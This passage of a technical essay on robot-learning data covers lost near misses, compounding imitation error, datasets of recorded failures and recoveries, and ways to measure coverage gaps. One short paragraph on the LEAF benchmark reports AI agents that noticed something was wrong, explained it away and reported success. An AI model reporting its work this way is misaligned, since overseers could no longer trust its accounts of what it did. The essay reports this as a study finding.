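or about 0.1%. A reader who counts them would conclude that near misses happen about once in 932 attempts, when they happened once in 50.

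A dataset can lose most of its near misses even if no single step is strict. Near misses can be lost when attempts are aborted, filtered for success, inspected or trimmed. If each of these four steps keeps a little under half of the near misses that reach it, about 5% survive all four. Each step can still keep almost 99% of ordinary attempts, so the people running it see very little data disappear.

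The formula covers only attempts that took place. Task selection and cautious operators have already lowered P(event) in those attempts, so even the 2% may be lower than the rate the robot would meet in a home.

Someone who knows the two retention rates can estimate the original counts. Dividing the ten remaining near misses by 0.05 gives the original 200, although with so few events the plausible range is roughly 100 to 370. The estimate depends just as much on the 5% rate, since the same ten would imply 500 if the laboratory had really kept 2% of its near misses. Finding that rate requires looking through the removed attempts, which is a good reason to count the near misses among them before deleting anything.

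### Zero near misses and the rule of three

Often a reader will search a dataset and find no near misses at all. Statisticians have a standard way of handling zero events, called the rule of three. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of a near miss and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for a small $p$ gives

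$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 3,000 attempts without a near miss would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

If the mug laboratory had removed all 200 near misses, a reader would find none in the remaining 9,310 episodes, and the rule would give an upper limit of 0.03%. The true rate was 2%, about 60 times higher. The limit is correct only for the kept episodes, from which the laboratory had removed every near miss. At the scale of the dataset that Hou and colleagues released, finding no unintended contact in 310,000 episodes would give a limit below 1 in 100,000, but inspectors had been looking for episodes with unintended contact in order to deal with them.

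If the laboratory keeps a fraction $r$ of near misses and $s$ of ordinary attempts, the limit for rare events becomes roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}\cdot\frac{s}{r}$$

With 95% and 5%, finding nothing in 9,310 episodes would support a limit of about 0.6%. The limit grows without bound as $r$ approaches zero, so a dataset of any size that retains no near misses cannot show how often they occur.

The rule also requires that the trials be independent and that the sensors cover the place where the event would happen. Robot data often won't meet these requirements. For example, fifty attempts by one operator at one table on one afternoon are not fifty independent trials.

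### Small errors and unfamiliar states

Leaving out near misses mainly affects people who are trying to judge a policy, but leaving out recoveries can also change what the policy does. The policy is trained on situations that the operators got into, but once it controls the robot arm, its own actions determine which images it receives next. If it grips a mug 1 cm too high, the mug tilts slightly and the camera image no longer resembles the training images. The next action is therefore less reliable, and the mug may tilt further. If the operators always gripped well, or inspectors removed the episodes in which they didn't, the dataset has no examples of how to level a tilting mug.

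Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can compound, with a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as follows. An attempt lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability $\epsilon$. Then

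$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's. One factor of $T$ is there because the policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake. The other is there because a mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the square as an inability to get back on track.

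For a mug episode of 450 steps and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, $T\epsilon$ is 0.045 and $T^2\epsilon$ is about 20. A policy that recovered at once from every mistake would average 0.045 bad steps per attempt, while the upper bound for one that never recovers is about 20. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the number of bad steps does grow as $T^2\epsilon$. The bound is a worst case, not a prediction, and it is uninformative once the error rate exceeds 1 in 450, because it is then larger than the 450 steps in the whole attempt.

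DAgger, the method behind many of the takeovers described earlier, fills in the missing states by asking the expert what to do in the situations the policy reaches. Each round trains a new policy on all the data collected so far, and at the end the engineers keep the policy that does best on validation data.

According to *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025), seeing states from its own attempts is what makes it possible for the policy to learn to recover. With enough data in each round, Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy $\hat\pi$ for which

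$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average error, over the states collected in $N$ rounds, of the best policy that could have been chosen in hindsight. The $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. The important term is $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert can level the mug in ten steps, $u$ is about 10 and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. If the wrong action drops and breaks a glass mug, no expert can recover, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* confirms that, without extra assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even when it can query the expert.

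DAgger's guarantee also requires on the order of $uT$ rounds, or thousands for the mug, whereas the takeover projects described earlier used two or three. People rely on DAgger because it tends to work in practice, and the theorem offers an explanation of why it might.

The quadratic bound treats each action as right or wrong, which doesn't suit joint angles, since almost every predicted angle is slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for continuous actions, error can grow exponentially rather than quadratically with the number of steps when a smooth, deterministic policy imitates a smooth, deterministic expert. This holds even in stable systems, where small disturbances die out by themselves. In the paper's simulation of a deliberately hard system, sending no commands ended up better than any of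 the learned policies.

Many modern policies predict actions in chunks, which is a partial defence. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that long enough chunks keep errors from building up in stable systems. Lazzati and colleagues found experimentally that chunking reduces compounding error, but that a policy predicting one action from a slightly old observation performed equally well on LIBERO. Both methods can keep a slightly high grip from getting steadily worse, but they don't give the policy an example of what to do with a mug that is already on its side.

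The other defence is suitable training data. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's demonstrations are sufficiently spread out and the expert's corrections stabilise the system. An inspector who removes detours and exaggerated corrections may also remove some of this spread. However, Sun and colleagues got better results from near-identical paths, which suggests that less spread can help, though perhaps only with small datasets. Demonstrations in which the operator deliberately leaves the path and returns to it would probably be more useful than generally untidy ones.

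### Are the missing episodes worth having?

Many engineers would discard failed demonstrations because they harm imitation. This is a fair concern for plain behaviour cloning, which trains the model to copy a fumble as much as a clean grasp. Some tools are built to remove failures. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) tested one on 100 recordings of a robot trying to grasp a banana, 40 of which showed failed attempts. The tool used ten successful recordings to decide which of the others to keep, and it was 16.3% better at picking out successes than the best alternative.

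However, a bad episode can be relabelled instead of deleted. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) looked for demonstrations whose written instruction didn't match the motion. When trained on all the data, the robot succeeded 73.8% of the time. Removing the suspicious demonstrations raised this to 78.8%, while correcting their instructions raised it to 90.0%. The dataset was small and these demonstrations were mislabelled rather than failed, but a failed demonstration, such as one with a dropped mug, can also be either deleted or relabelled.

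A model can also learn from failures without copying them. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) uses them to train a reward model, which scores attempts. Hou and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset and can give failed attempts a negative reward. On three tasks with two cooperating robots, training on successes alone gave success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Training on equal numbers of successes and failures gave 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8. With two failures for every success, the rates were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. If each rate comes from ten trials, as in their single-task tests, these differences amount to only one or two trials each, too few to show which ratio is best.

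The method also shows why the time of a failure is worth recording. The last step of a failed attempt gets a reward of −1, and each earlier step gets 0.999 times the reward of the step after it. In a 450-step episode, the first step would get −0.64 even if everything went well until the final second. A record of when the trouble began would make it possible to assign these penalties much more fairly.

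The main reasons to simulate hazards instead are cost and safety. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate from autonomous driving that an hour of real recording costs about $180 and an hour of comparable simulation costs $2.20. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, and it can record every contact. *LEAF* (2026), a test of whether robots run by AI agents notice and fix their own mistakes, produced 2,260 failures in at most 89.6 simulated hours. Hou and colleagues found that simulated data can help real robots. When they went from equal amounts of real and simulated data to five times as much simulated data, one model's success rate on the hardest of four tasks rose from 0.5 to 0.7.

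But someone has to think of a hazard before simulating it. The 20,000 simulated recordings that Hou and colleagues released copy the tasks, object layouts and instructions of their real ones, so they reflect the same choices about what to include. A simulator also can't show how often a child reaches for the mug in real kitchens, because the programmer chooses the rate it uses. Simulation seems best for practising responses to known dangers, especially those that nobody should stage with a real person, but finding out which dangers occur, and how often, requires real recordings.

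Pretrained models also weaken the case for recording hazards, because a VLA starts from a model that has already seen many pictures and descriptions of knives, stoves and toddlers. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* says such general data provide far more common sense than any robot dataset. This is probably right for recognising visible hazards, and a laboratory needn't record hot pans repeatedly to teach a robot that they burn. However, the survey also says general data contain nothing about contact or consequences. They can teach a robot that coffee is hot, but not how fast its arm can turn a full mug without spilling it.

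Broad knowledge also doesn't ensure that a robot notices when it has gone wrong. In the trajectories that *LEAF* released, the models failed about twice as often as they succeeded. The tests included deliberate traps, and 640 of the 3,303 trajectories were retries without any memory of earlier attempts, so this isn't a normal failure rate. Still, the failures suggest that a laboratory should test what a model knows about danger before relying on it. Recordings of real near misses would make good test cases.

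Finally, robots can learn at work, where they will meet whatever the laboratory left out. DAgger's theory supports this, and the gains that Amin and colleagues got from training on a robot's own attempts suggest it can work in practice. It is also the only approach that samples the conditions the robot actually faces. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an event that happens once in 10,000 attempts. One robot doing 200 tasks a day would need five months, and a fleet of a hundred such robots would need a day and a half.

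This is a strong argument for a large fleet, but the drawback is that the first examples involve real customers. The company also has to keep what the fleet records. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, describes near misses at work as common but often ignored, and if a robot passes 2 cm from a hand and completes its task, nobody has a reason to file a report. Some evidence is also lost when supervisors intervene. If one of them stops the arm 30 cm from a hand, the recording can't show whether the policy would have stopped by itself. If the company then puts its deployment data through the same success filter and inspection, it will remove most of the near misses again.

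## What recorded failures and recoveries add

Several recent projects keep the failed attempts that ordinary filtering removes, or produce failures on purpose. Training on these failures often helps, though how much varies a lot. The source of a failure also matters, because a robot dropping a mug by accident provides different evidence from a robot programmed to drop it.

### Where the failures come from

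A failure is spontaneous if it happened while a policy or an operator was trying to do the task. *RoboFailAtlas* ran π0.5, a VLA, on 85 tasks in two simulators and kept complete recordings of 85,969 failures and 38,385 successes. *LIBERO-RECOVER* ran six policies on the 130 LIBERO tasks without introducing disturbances and saved the simulator's state after each failure, which produced 2,178 scenarios for testing whether a policy can recover.

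A failure is staged if someone sets up the failed situation by hand. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) staged failures on a real table, for example by leaving a cup brush outside the tube it should have gone into. They then recorded a person or a teleoperated robot correcting the failures.

Failures can also be scripted. In *RoboFAC*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) made 8,960 simulated failures by replacing one step of a working program with a faulty one, such as a grasp in the wrong place. They recorded another 480 failures on a real arm by teleoperation, presumably with the operator failing on purpose. *LEAF* hides a trap in each of 40 simulated tasks, such as a lock that opens only anticlockwise, but does not script the robot's mistakes.

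Finally, a recorded failure can be an edited recording of a success. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) edited successful real-robot episodes without changing the robot's motion. In some, they changed the instruction, so a robot that had correctly shelved a mug might appear to have failed to put it in the sink. In others, they replaced the final image with the first, as if the robot had achieved nothing. They also made more successes by swapping the first and last images, which turns "open drawer" into "close drawer". For testing, they recorded a small set called UR5-Fail by running a policy on a real arm and labelling its successes and failures by hand.

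Simulation describes where a failure happened, and the other terms describe how it came about, so a record needs a field for each:

| Origin and setting | Example | Frequency | Cause | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, real | UR5-Fail | Yes, if the team counted every attempt | Has to be inferred | Yes, if sensors captured the effects |
| Spontaneous, simulated | *RoboFailAtlas* | Only for that policy in that simulator | Inferred, but researchers can replay a saved state to test it | Only as good as the simulated physics |
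| Staged, real | Ge and colleagues | No | The setup is known, but not what would normally lead to it | Partly |
| Scripted, simulated | Ye and colleagues | No | Known exactly | Only as good as the simulated physics |
| Edited success | Pacaud and colleagues | No | The edit | None, because nothing went wrong |

Even a large collection of spontaneous failures may not give a usable failure rate. In *RoboFailAtlas*, 56% of the recordings from one simulator are failures, compared with 95% from the other, so the rate depends on the tasks and the simulator as well as the policy. About 70% of the 29,500 recordings in its labelled subset are failures because the team selected seven failures for every three successes. UR5-Fail has roughly equal numbers of successes and failures for a similar reason.

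Recoveries are even easier to miscount. For *LIBERO-RECOVER*, four operators recorded 3,184 recoveries from 413 failures, or about eight per failure. Unless each record identifies the original failure, a reader could overestimate the number of distinct failures eightfold. The test scenarios also differ from the original failures, because the evaluation program shifts each object by up to 2 cm and starts the robot with its gripper forced open or closed. An accurate label for these scenarios would be "spontaneous, then altered".

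DROID also includes failed episodes, but published descriptions can report them in different units. *WorldLine* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 60 hours of failed trajectories for each of two video models trained on DROID, alongside 450 hours of data with actions. Readers can't convert these hours into an episode count or a failure rate without knowing how long the failed attempts lasted. DROID consists of human demonstrations, so these are presumably operators' failures, which may look quite different from a policy's.

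If a laboratory pools 100 spontaneous drops with 900 scripted ones and doesn't label them, a reader will mostly learn which kinds of drops the programmer thought of. Pacaud and colleagues compared their synthetic failures with those of a policy they ran on 92 simulated tasks. They labelled three failed episodes per task and found a similar overall mix of failure types. This supports their choice of types for that policy, but it doesn't show how often a real robot would fail.

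### Training policies on recoveries

Ge and colleagues report the clearest gains. They trained a two-armed robot on four tabletop tasks: inserting a brush, sweeping a table, placing a disk and stacking cubes. They tested each policy 80 times from a normal start and 80 times from a failed state.

| Training data for each task | Success from normal start | Success from failed start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
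| The same, plus 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| The same 50, plus 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| The same 50, plus 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| All 400 robot successes, robot recoveries and human recoveries, simply mixed | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same 400, with the *EgoRecovery* method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

In the human recordings, a person wearing cameras makes the correction with their own hands. People recorded about 517 recoveries an hour this way, compared with 49 by teleoperation. But a hand doesn't move or make contact like a gripper, so the method doesn't train the robot to copy it. The training program keeps only a rough profile of how much correction remains over a short period, and discards the direction of the correction. The robot learns directions and contact from its own 50 recoveries. Another part of the model, the gate, estimates whether the robot currently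 needs to recover, and lets the correction signal affect the robot's actions only if so. When the researchers left the signal on all the time, success from normal starts fell from 80% to 70%.

These results depend on the failures being predictable. In the test, the robot starts from failures that differ in detail from those in training but are of the same kinds, such as a brush outside its tube. An 85% success rate therefore means the robot can usually correct the kinds of mistakes its trainers anticipated. Each policy also comes from a single training run.

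*LIBERO-RECOVER* reports a much less encouraging result. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of standard LIBERO attempts, but in only 23.0% of attempts that start from a saved failure. (The paper's text gives 20.8%, but its results for the four task suites average 23.0%.) Adding the human recoveries to its training data raised its recovery rate to 25.4%, while standard success fell to 96.6%. Another policy, GR00T N1.5, improved from 17.8% to 21.2% on recovery and from 86.5% to 87.2% on standard tasks.

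Several things could explain the difference. The 3,184 recoveries cover 110 types of task, or about 29 each, whereas the four tabletop tasks had 350 each. The failures are also more varied. The easiest need only another try, but the hardest require the robot to clear away something that the original task never involved, and none of the six policies ever did this in the largest task suite. On ordinary tasks, a policy that already succeeds 97% of the time has little room to improve. The tabletop robot had much more room, but its gain from 37.5% to 56.3% came with twice as many robot demonstrations, so some of the gain may be unrelated to recovery.

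*LIBERO-RECOVER* suggests another explanation, which is that a policy may be able to recover from a failure but not detect it. The value of the gate in the tabletop experiment fits this explanation, as does the effect of action chunks. The saved failures became harder to recover from as chunk length increased from 4 to 32 actions, probably because a robot partway through a long chunk is carrying out a plan made before the problem was visible. Chunking may therefore reduce the build-up of small errors but slow the response to a large one.

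Ideally, a test of recovery data compares it with the same amount of ordinary data. *RoboFailAtlas* reports such a comparison on a real arm, using operators' corrections of the policy's own failures on two block tasks. The policy trained on corrections did 7 percentage points better than the one trained on additional ordinary demonstrations. With 100 attempts per policy, this difference could easily be due to chance.

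### Training models to judge attempts

Failures can also teach a separate model to judge what the robot is doing. For *RoboFailAtlas*, the researchers trained a reward model to look at recent images and predict the task's progress $A$, its final success $T$ and any failures. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. The reward at evaluation point $k$ was

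$$r_k = \hat{A}_k - \hat{A}_{k-1} + d_k\hat{T}_k - p_k^{\text{type}} - d_k\,p_k^{\text{out}}$$

where hats mark the model's predictions and $d_k$ is 1 at the end of an attempt and 0 before that. The two $p$ terms are penalties for the type of failure and for the task conditions left unmet at the end. Suppose that the mug slips, the estimated progress drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and the model is 90% confident that it saw a slip. The penalty for the type is 0.025 × 0.9, or about 0.02, so the reward is −0.27 instead of −0.25.

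This adjustment is small, but the results differed considerably. On five simulated tasks, the original policy averaged 38.0% success. Reinforcement learning raised this to 40.8% using the simulator's own success signal and to 40.0% using predicted progress and success. With the failure penalties, it reached 50.6%. Two of the five tasks account for about four-fifths of the gain over the simulator's signal, and the team used one training seed, so the experiment is worth repeating before anyone relies on the average.

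Failure labels can also help choose which parts of successful demonstrations to train on. The team identified the kinds of action that failed most often and gave the policy more training on the parts of expert demonstrations that showed them. Average success rose to 46.2%, compared with 39.6% for randomly chosen parts, although success on one task fell by 7 points.

Failures made by editing real episodes can help train a failure detector, even though the robot did nothing wrong in the original episodes. Pacaud and colleagues started with a general vision-language model that judged 73% of the UR5-Fail examples correctly. Its accuracy was 72% after training on simulated failures alone and 68% after training on edited real episodes alone, but 83% after training on both. Training on both also gave the best results on two other real-world test sets.

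The detector also helped a real robot. It checked the robot's plan and each step, and could trigger up to three retries. When people moved or swapped objects during the task, successes rose from 9 to 38 out of 60 attempts. Without disturbances, they rose from 34 to 44. The untrained model also helped when there were disturbances, raising successes to 25, but without them it lowered successes to 28, presumably because it stopped attempts that were going well.

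Ye and colleagues used the failures they generated to train a model that takes a video of the robot and suggests a correction. Over four real tasks with up to five attempts each, it raised the success rate from 47.5% to 61.25%. But when Pacaud and colleagues tested the same model on real-robot datasets from other sources, it correctly judged only 25% of the steps in one and 54% in another. This may be partly because the model learned from videos, while these tests use images from before and after each step. It had done much better on Ye and colleagues' own real videos, where the failures followed the same six categories as its training data. A dataset's record should therefore include the categories its makers used to generate failures, because they may limit which failures a model trained on it can recognise.

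Recorded failures can help one policy much more than another. Zheng and colleagues trained a model to predict video of what a robot's planned actions would do, on data that included about 200 hours of failures. A policy proposes 32 possible motions, the model predicts a video for each, and a second model picks the best. Leaving out the failures lowered the success rate of one policy, π0.5, only from 78.0% to 77.2%, but lowered that of another, LingBot-VLA, from 62.4% to 51.6%. The 32 proposals were the same in both versions, so the failures must have changed how well the models ranked them.

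### What to record about an event

An episode can include several failures, or a failure and then a success. Annotators for *RoboFailAtlas* found 26,843 failure events in 20,512 failed recordings, and events in 379 of the 8,988 successful ones. Each event therefore needs its own entry, linked to its episode. For the tilting mug that an operator rescued at second 31, the entry might look like this:

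| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin and setting | Spontaneous, real robot |
| History before the event | Full recording from the start of the episode |
| Onset | 29.5 seconds, give or take 1 second |
| Type | Grasp slip |
| Suspected cause | Grip on the rim (hypothesis) |
| Who noticed | Operator 3, at 31 seconds; no sign that the policy did |
| Recovery action | Operator levels and regrips the mug, 31 to 35 seconds |
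| Final state | Mug upright on the shelf, no visible damage |
| Labeller and confidence | Labelling model, checked by a person; type certain, cause uncertain |

*History before the event* shows what changed. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, giving OpenVLA-OFT the first image of the task raised recovery from 23.0% to 26.8%, while GR00T N1.5 gained only about one point. The human recordings by Ge and colleagues start after someone has arranged the failure, so they contain neither the history nor the onset of the failure, and the provenance record should mark both as absent.

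The *onset* time recorded for a failure needs an error range. *LIBERO-RECOVER* used a vision-language model to time each failure from video to a tenth of a second, but a model can be wrong by much more than that.

*RoboFailAtlas* keeps separate lists of 36 failure types, which describe what went wrong, and 15 final states, which describe what was left undone. A slip followed by a good regrasp and a slip that leaves the mug on the floor have the same type, so they would be hard to tell apart without the final state. The source of the final state also matters, since in one of the project's examples the simulator reports success while the gripper is still holding the bread it should have put down.

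The *cause* field should usually hold a hypothesis, because a wrong cause stated confidently could lead an engineer to repair the wrong part. *RoboFailAtlas* allows only "hypothesis" or "unknown" in this field, and its instructions tell the labelling model not to infer a cause just because one event came before another. A correct cause is still very valuable. In *LEAF*, where the designers know the cause, telling it to the strongest AI agents removed most of their errors.

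*Who noticed* needs a separate answer for the policy, the operator, any monitoring program and later reviewers. Agents in *LEAF* have to state at the end whether they finished the task. Some noticed that something looked wrong, explained it away and reported success. Others made mistakes but fixed them, so the outcome alone doesn't show that anything went wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on its first attempt in half of the tests, and 87% of those successes included an error that it had repaired.

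The record of a *recovery action* needs an end time as well as a start time. Ge and colleagues had annotators add one timestamp per episode to mark when correction ended and ordinary work resumed. When they stopped using this boundary to restrict the correction signal, the success rate from failed starts dropped from 85% to 55%.

A record needs *labeller and confidence* because programs now do much of the labelling. For *RoboFailAtlas*, Google's Gemini produced the first version of the labels. Those labels had 82.2% agreement with a reference set settled by people, while two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The two percentages may not be directly comparable, but the gap suggests that readers should know which labels a person has checked. Annotators also need an "unknown" option, because the recovery state was known for only 62% of the recordings in the project's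 test set.

### Failures that could hurt someone

Nearly everything in these datasets concerns the task, such as the robot missing a block, dropping a microphone or leaving rubbish on the table. None of the 36 failure types in *RoboFailAtlas* refers to a person. The closest are prohibited contact, entering a forbidden region, exceeding a physical limit and spilling something, and they apply only when the task includes a rule against them. A laboratory could apply these categories to people by adding rules such as "stay 40 cm from any hand", but it would need sensors to measure that distance.

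Ye and colleagues discard simulated runs in which the robot unexpectedly hits its surroundings. This limits each failure to the fault they scripted, but it also removes collisions from the data, much as inspecting successful demonstrations does. *LIBERO-RECOVER* has a category for collisions, and it cites a separate simulated benchmark, LIBERO-Safety, that focuses on safety-critical failures and undesired interactions. Like other simulated data, such a benchmark can't show how often people reach towards a real robot or what happens to a hand the robot hits.

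Staging near misses with real people would fill part of this gap, but the ethical limits are strict. Pacaud and colleagues consider it unsafe to collect failures by simply running policies, even on robots that handle objects. Volunteers can't meaningfully consent to a risk that researchers can't bound, and the risk from a policy chosen because it fails is hard to bound. A household robot would also meet young children, who can't give informed consent themselves. People who know exactly when the arm will approach won't react as they would in their own kitchen, but if the timing is hidden from them, they haven't fully agreed to the risk.

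Safer substitutes exist, but each changes what the data can show. A dummy hand with force sensors can measure an impact, but it doesn't flinch or pull away. Limiting the arm to a harmless speed lets it work near a volunteer, but reveals little about whether it would stop in time at normal speed. With a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, an arm moving at 1 m/s needs 10 cm to stop, while one moving at 0.1 m/s needs 1 mm. A policy that always stops short of a hand in the slow test could still hit it at full speed. The record of a staged near miss should include the substitute used, the speed and force limits, and what the participant knew beforehand.

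Laboratories and companies can at least keep recordings of unstaged near misses. If a robot arm passes 2 cm from a colleague's hand during an ordinary demonstration, keeping the recording puts nobody at further physical risk, and the ethical problem is mostly privacy.

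## Stating what a dataset does not cover

Even when a laboratory keeps its near misses, readers can't tell which conditions it never recorded unless it also declares what the data should cover. That declaration is the reference domain: the set of bodies, tasks, places and conditions against which people judge coverage. A coverage gap is a part of the domain for which the dataset holds no data or too little:

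$$G = \{\,c \in R : n(c) < m(c)\,\}$$

Here $R$ is the reference domain, divided into combinations of conditions $c$. The number of usable episodes for a combination is $n(c)$, and $m(c)$ is the smallest number the laboratory considers enough. *RoboFACTS* (Lorite-Mora, 2026) uses the same comparison to list the robot trials a team still has to run.

The minimum number of episodes needed to cover a condition depends on what the data are for. Fifty episodes may be enough to train a small model to shelve a mug, but by the rule of three, 50 attempts without a near miss show only that the near-miss rate is probably below 6%. A dataset that covers every condition well enough for training can therefore still have hundreds of gaps when it is used for a safety assessment.

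Nobody can test whether a dataset is "diverse" without a reference domain. If the mug laboratory records in 40 kitchens, always by day and with nobody else in the room, its data cover "empty kitchens in daylight" quite well but leave out most of "homes with children, at any hour". Which of these domains matters depends on where someone plans to use the robot, so it can't be determined by measuring the files.

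### Why a condition is missing

A gap can have several causes, and they call for different responses:

| Kind of gap | Example for the mug arm | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Known gap | No episodes in near darkness with two of the grippers | The count, and any plan to collect more |
| Deliberate exclusion | No boiling water, because a spill could burn the operator | The reason, and who approved it |
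| Condition that the sensors could not capture | Someone standing behind the arm | The unobserved area, with a note that the event may have occurred |
| Gap that nobody has thought of | A glass shelf that the camera barely registers | How the laboratory searched for missing factors |

Another week of recording might close a known gap, but a deliberate exclusion may require limiting how customers use the robot. If the sensors can't see a person behind the arm, recording more episodes won't help until someone adds or moves a sensor.

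A laboratory can't list gaps it hasn't thought of. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) gives the example of robot software that distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Testers could try all three and never discover that the software doesn't handle snow sensibly. A laboratory can at least record who chose the factors and which accident reports or customer logs they consulted. When someone later proposes a new factor, such as the shelf's material, the laboratory should mark old episodes "unknown" for that factor until someone checks them.

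### A dataset with 72% of its combinations empty

Suppose the mug laboratory expands and declares a domain with 4 robot bodies, 3 grippers, 5 lighting conditions, 6 classes of object and 3 levels of human presence: nobody in the room, someone out of reach, and someone within reach. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a paper on robot learning, gives formulas for the number of combinations and the number of pairs of levels when factor $j$ has $n_j$ levels:

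$$N_{\text{all}} = \prod_{j} n_j, \qquad N_{\text{pairs}} = \sum_{j<k} n_j\,n_k$$

The laboratory's domain has 4 × 3 × 5 × 6 × 3 = 1,080 combinations. A pair combines one level of one factor with one level of another, such as a glass in near darkness. The five factors can be matched two at a time in ten ways, which gives 12 + 20 + 24 + 12 + 15 + 18 + 9 + 30 + 15 + 18 = 173 pairs.

The laboratory has data for 300 combinations:

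| Human presence | What the laboratory recorded | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Every body, gripper and object class, in four of the five lighting conditions | 288 |
| Nobody | One arm with one gripper lifting a mug in near darkness | 1 |
| Someone out of reach | The same arm and gripper in daylight, with all six object classes | 6 |
| Someone within reach | The same arm and gripper in daylight, with five object classes | 5 |

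Each of the 21 levels appears at least once in the dataset, but 780 combinations of levels (72%) have no data. These include 355 of the 360 combinations with someone within reach.

At 50 episodes per combination, the laboratory can truthfully advertise 15,000 episodes with four robots, three grippers, five kinds of lighting, six kinds of object and people present. If it records another 15,000 episodes in the same conditions, the total doubles, but the 780 combinations still have no episodes.

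The number of combinations also depends on which factors the laboratory declares. Adding four kinds of table surface would raise it to 4,320 and the number of pairs to 257. A coverage percentage is hard to interpret without the list of factors, because a long list makes any dataset look sparse and a short one can leave out the condition that matters.

### Levels, pairs and combinations

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a family of coverage measures that includes all of these counts:

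$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

$U^t$ is the set of valid combinations of $t$ levels from different factors, and $D^t$ is the set of those that appear in the data. With $t = 1$ the formula counts single levels, with $t = 2$ pairs, and with $t = 5$ the laboratory's full combinations:

| Measure | Possible | In the laboratory's data | Fewest combinations that could include them all |
|---|---|---|---|
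| Single levels | 21 | 21 (100%) | 6 |
| Pairs | 173 | 144 (83%) | 30 |
| Full combinations | 1,080 | 300 (28%) | 1,080 |

Pairwise coverage is a useful compromise because it finds problems that checking single levels would miss. Of the 29 missing pairs, 19 involve a person. But a dataset could include every pair with 30 well-chosen combinations and still leave 97% of the domain empty.

Leaving some combinations of conditions out of a training dataset may be acceptable. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm put one of four objects into one of four containers and then pressed one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. After training on four tasks that included every object, container and button, the policy succeeded in 0.83% of attempts at the others. A policy trained on 16 tasks that included every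 object-container, object-button and container-button pair succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48. Training on all 64 tasks with the same total number of demonstrations gave 78.6%.

Closing some gaps may take little additional data. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a sparsely trained policy with one demonstration per task, its success rate on combinations outside the original training set rose from 0.4% to 54.7%.

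These results come from combinations of instructions in simulation and may not hold for physical conditions such as lighting. Wang and colleagues warn that longer tasks may require coverage of more than pairs. A hazard can depend on three conditions at once. The dataset might include glasses in near darkness, hands close to glasses, and hands in near darkness, but never a hand close to a glass in near darkness.

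Once a robot is in use, engineers can compare its logs with the training data. *Systematic Training and Testing* gives a second measure for this, which amounts to:

$$M_t = 1 - \frac{|A_t \cap B_t|}{|B_t|}$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of combinations of $t$ levels in the training data, $B_t$ is the set that the robot encountered in use, and $M_t$ is the share of $B_t$ that is missing from $A_t$. Suppose a customer has one of the laboratory's other arms with one of its other grippers. The robot works in daylight and near darkness, with mugs and three other object classes, and with people at all three distances. If its log includes every possible combination of these levels, it includes 45 pairs, and 11 of them (24%) are missing from the training data, compared with 17% for the domain as a whole. The training data include 4 of the customer's 24 full combinations.

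Because this measure uses conditions that actually occurred, it is the best of these measures for finding out whether a gap matters to a particular customer. But no one can calculate it until the customer has already encountered the missing conditions.

### Situations and behaviour within a combination

Two episodes in the same combination can still differ a lot. A person within reach might be reading a newspaper or grabbing the same mug as the robot. Situation coverage, a measure that Alexander and colleagues proposed for testing autonomous robots, can include such differences. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) defines it as the proportion of all the situations the software could conceivably encounter that some test set has tested:

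$$SC = \frac{\text{distinct situations tested}}{\text{distinct situations possible}}$$

For training data, the numerator would be the situations recorded. Alexander and colleagues distinguish macro coverage, of what was in the scene, from micro coverage, of what happened during the run. "Someone within reach" is macro, and "a hand crosses the arm's path as the gripper closes" is micro. *SASSI* (Lesage and Alexander, 2021) applies the approach to robots that work alongside people by defining the components of each interaction. The mug laboratory could likewise replace its three levels of human presence with distance, direction of approach, and whether the person wants the same object.

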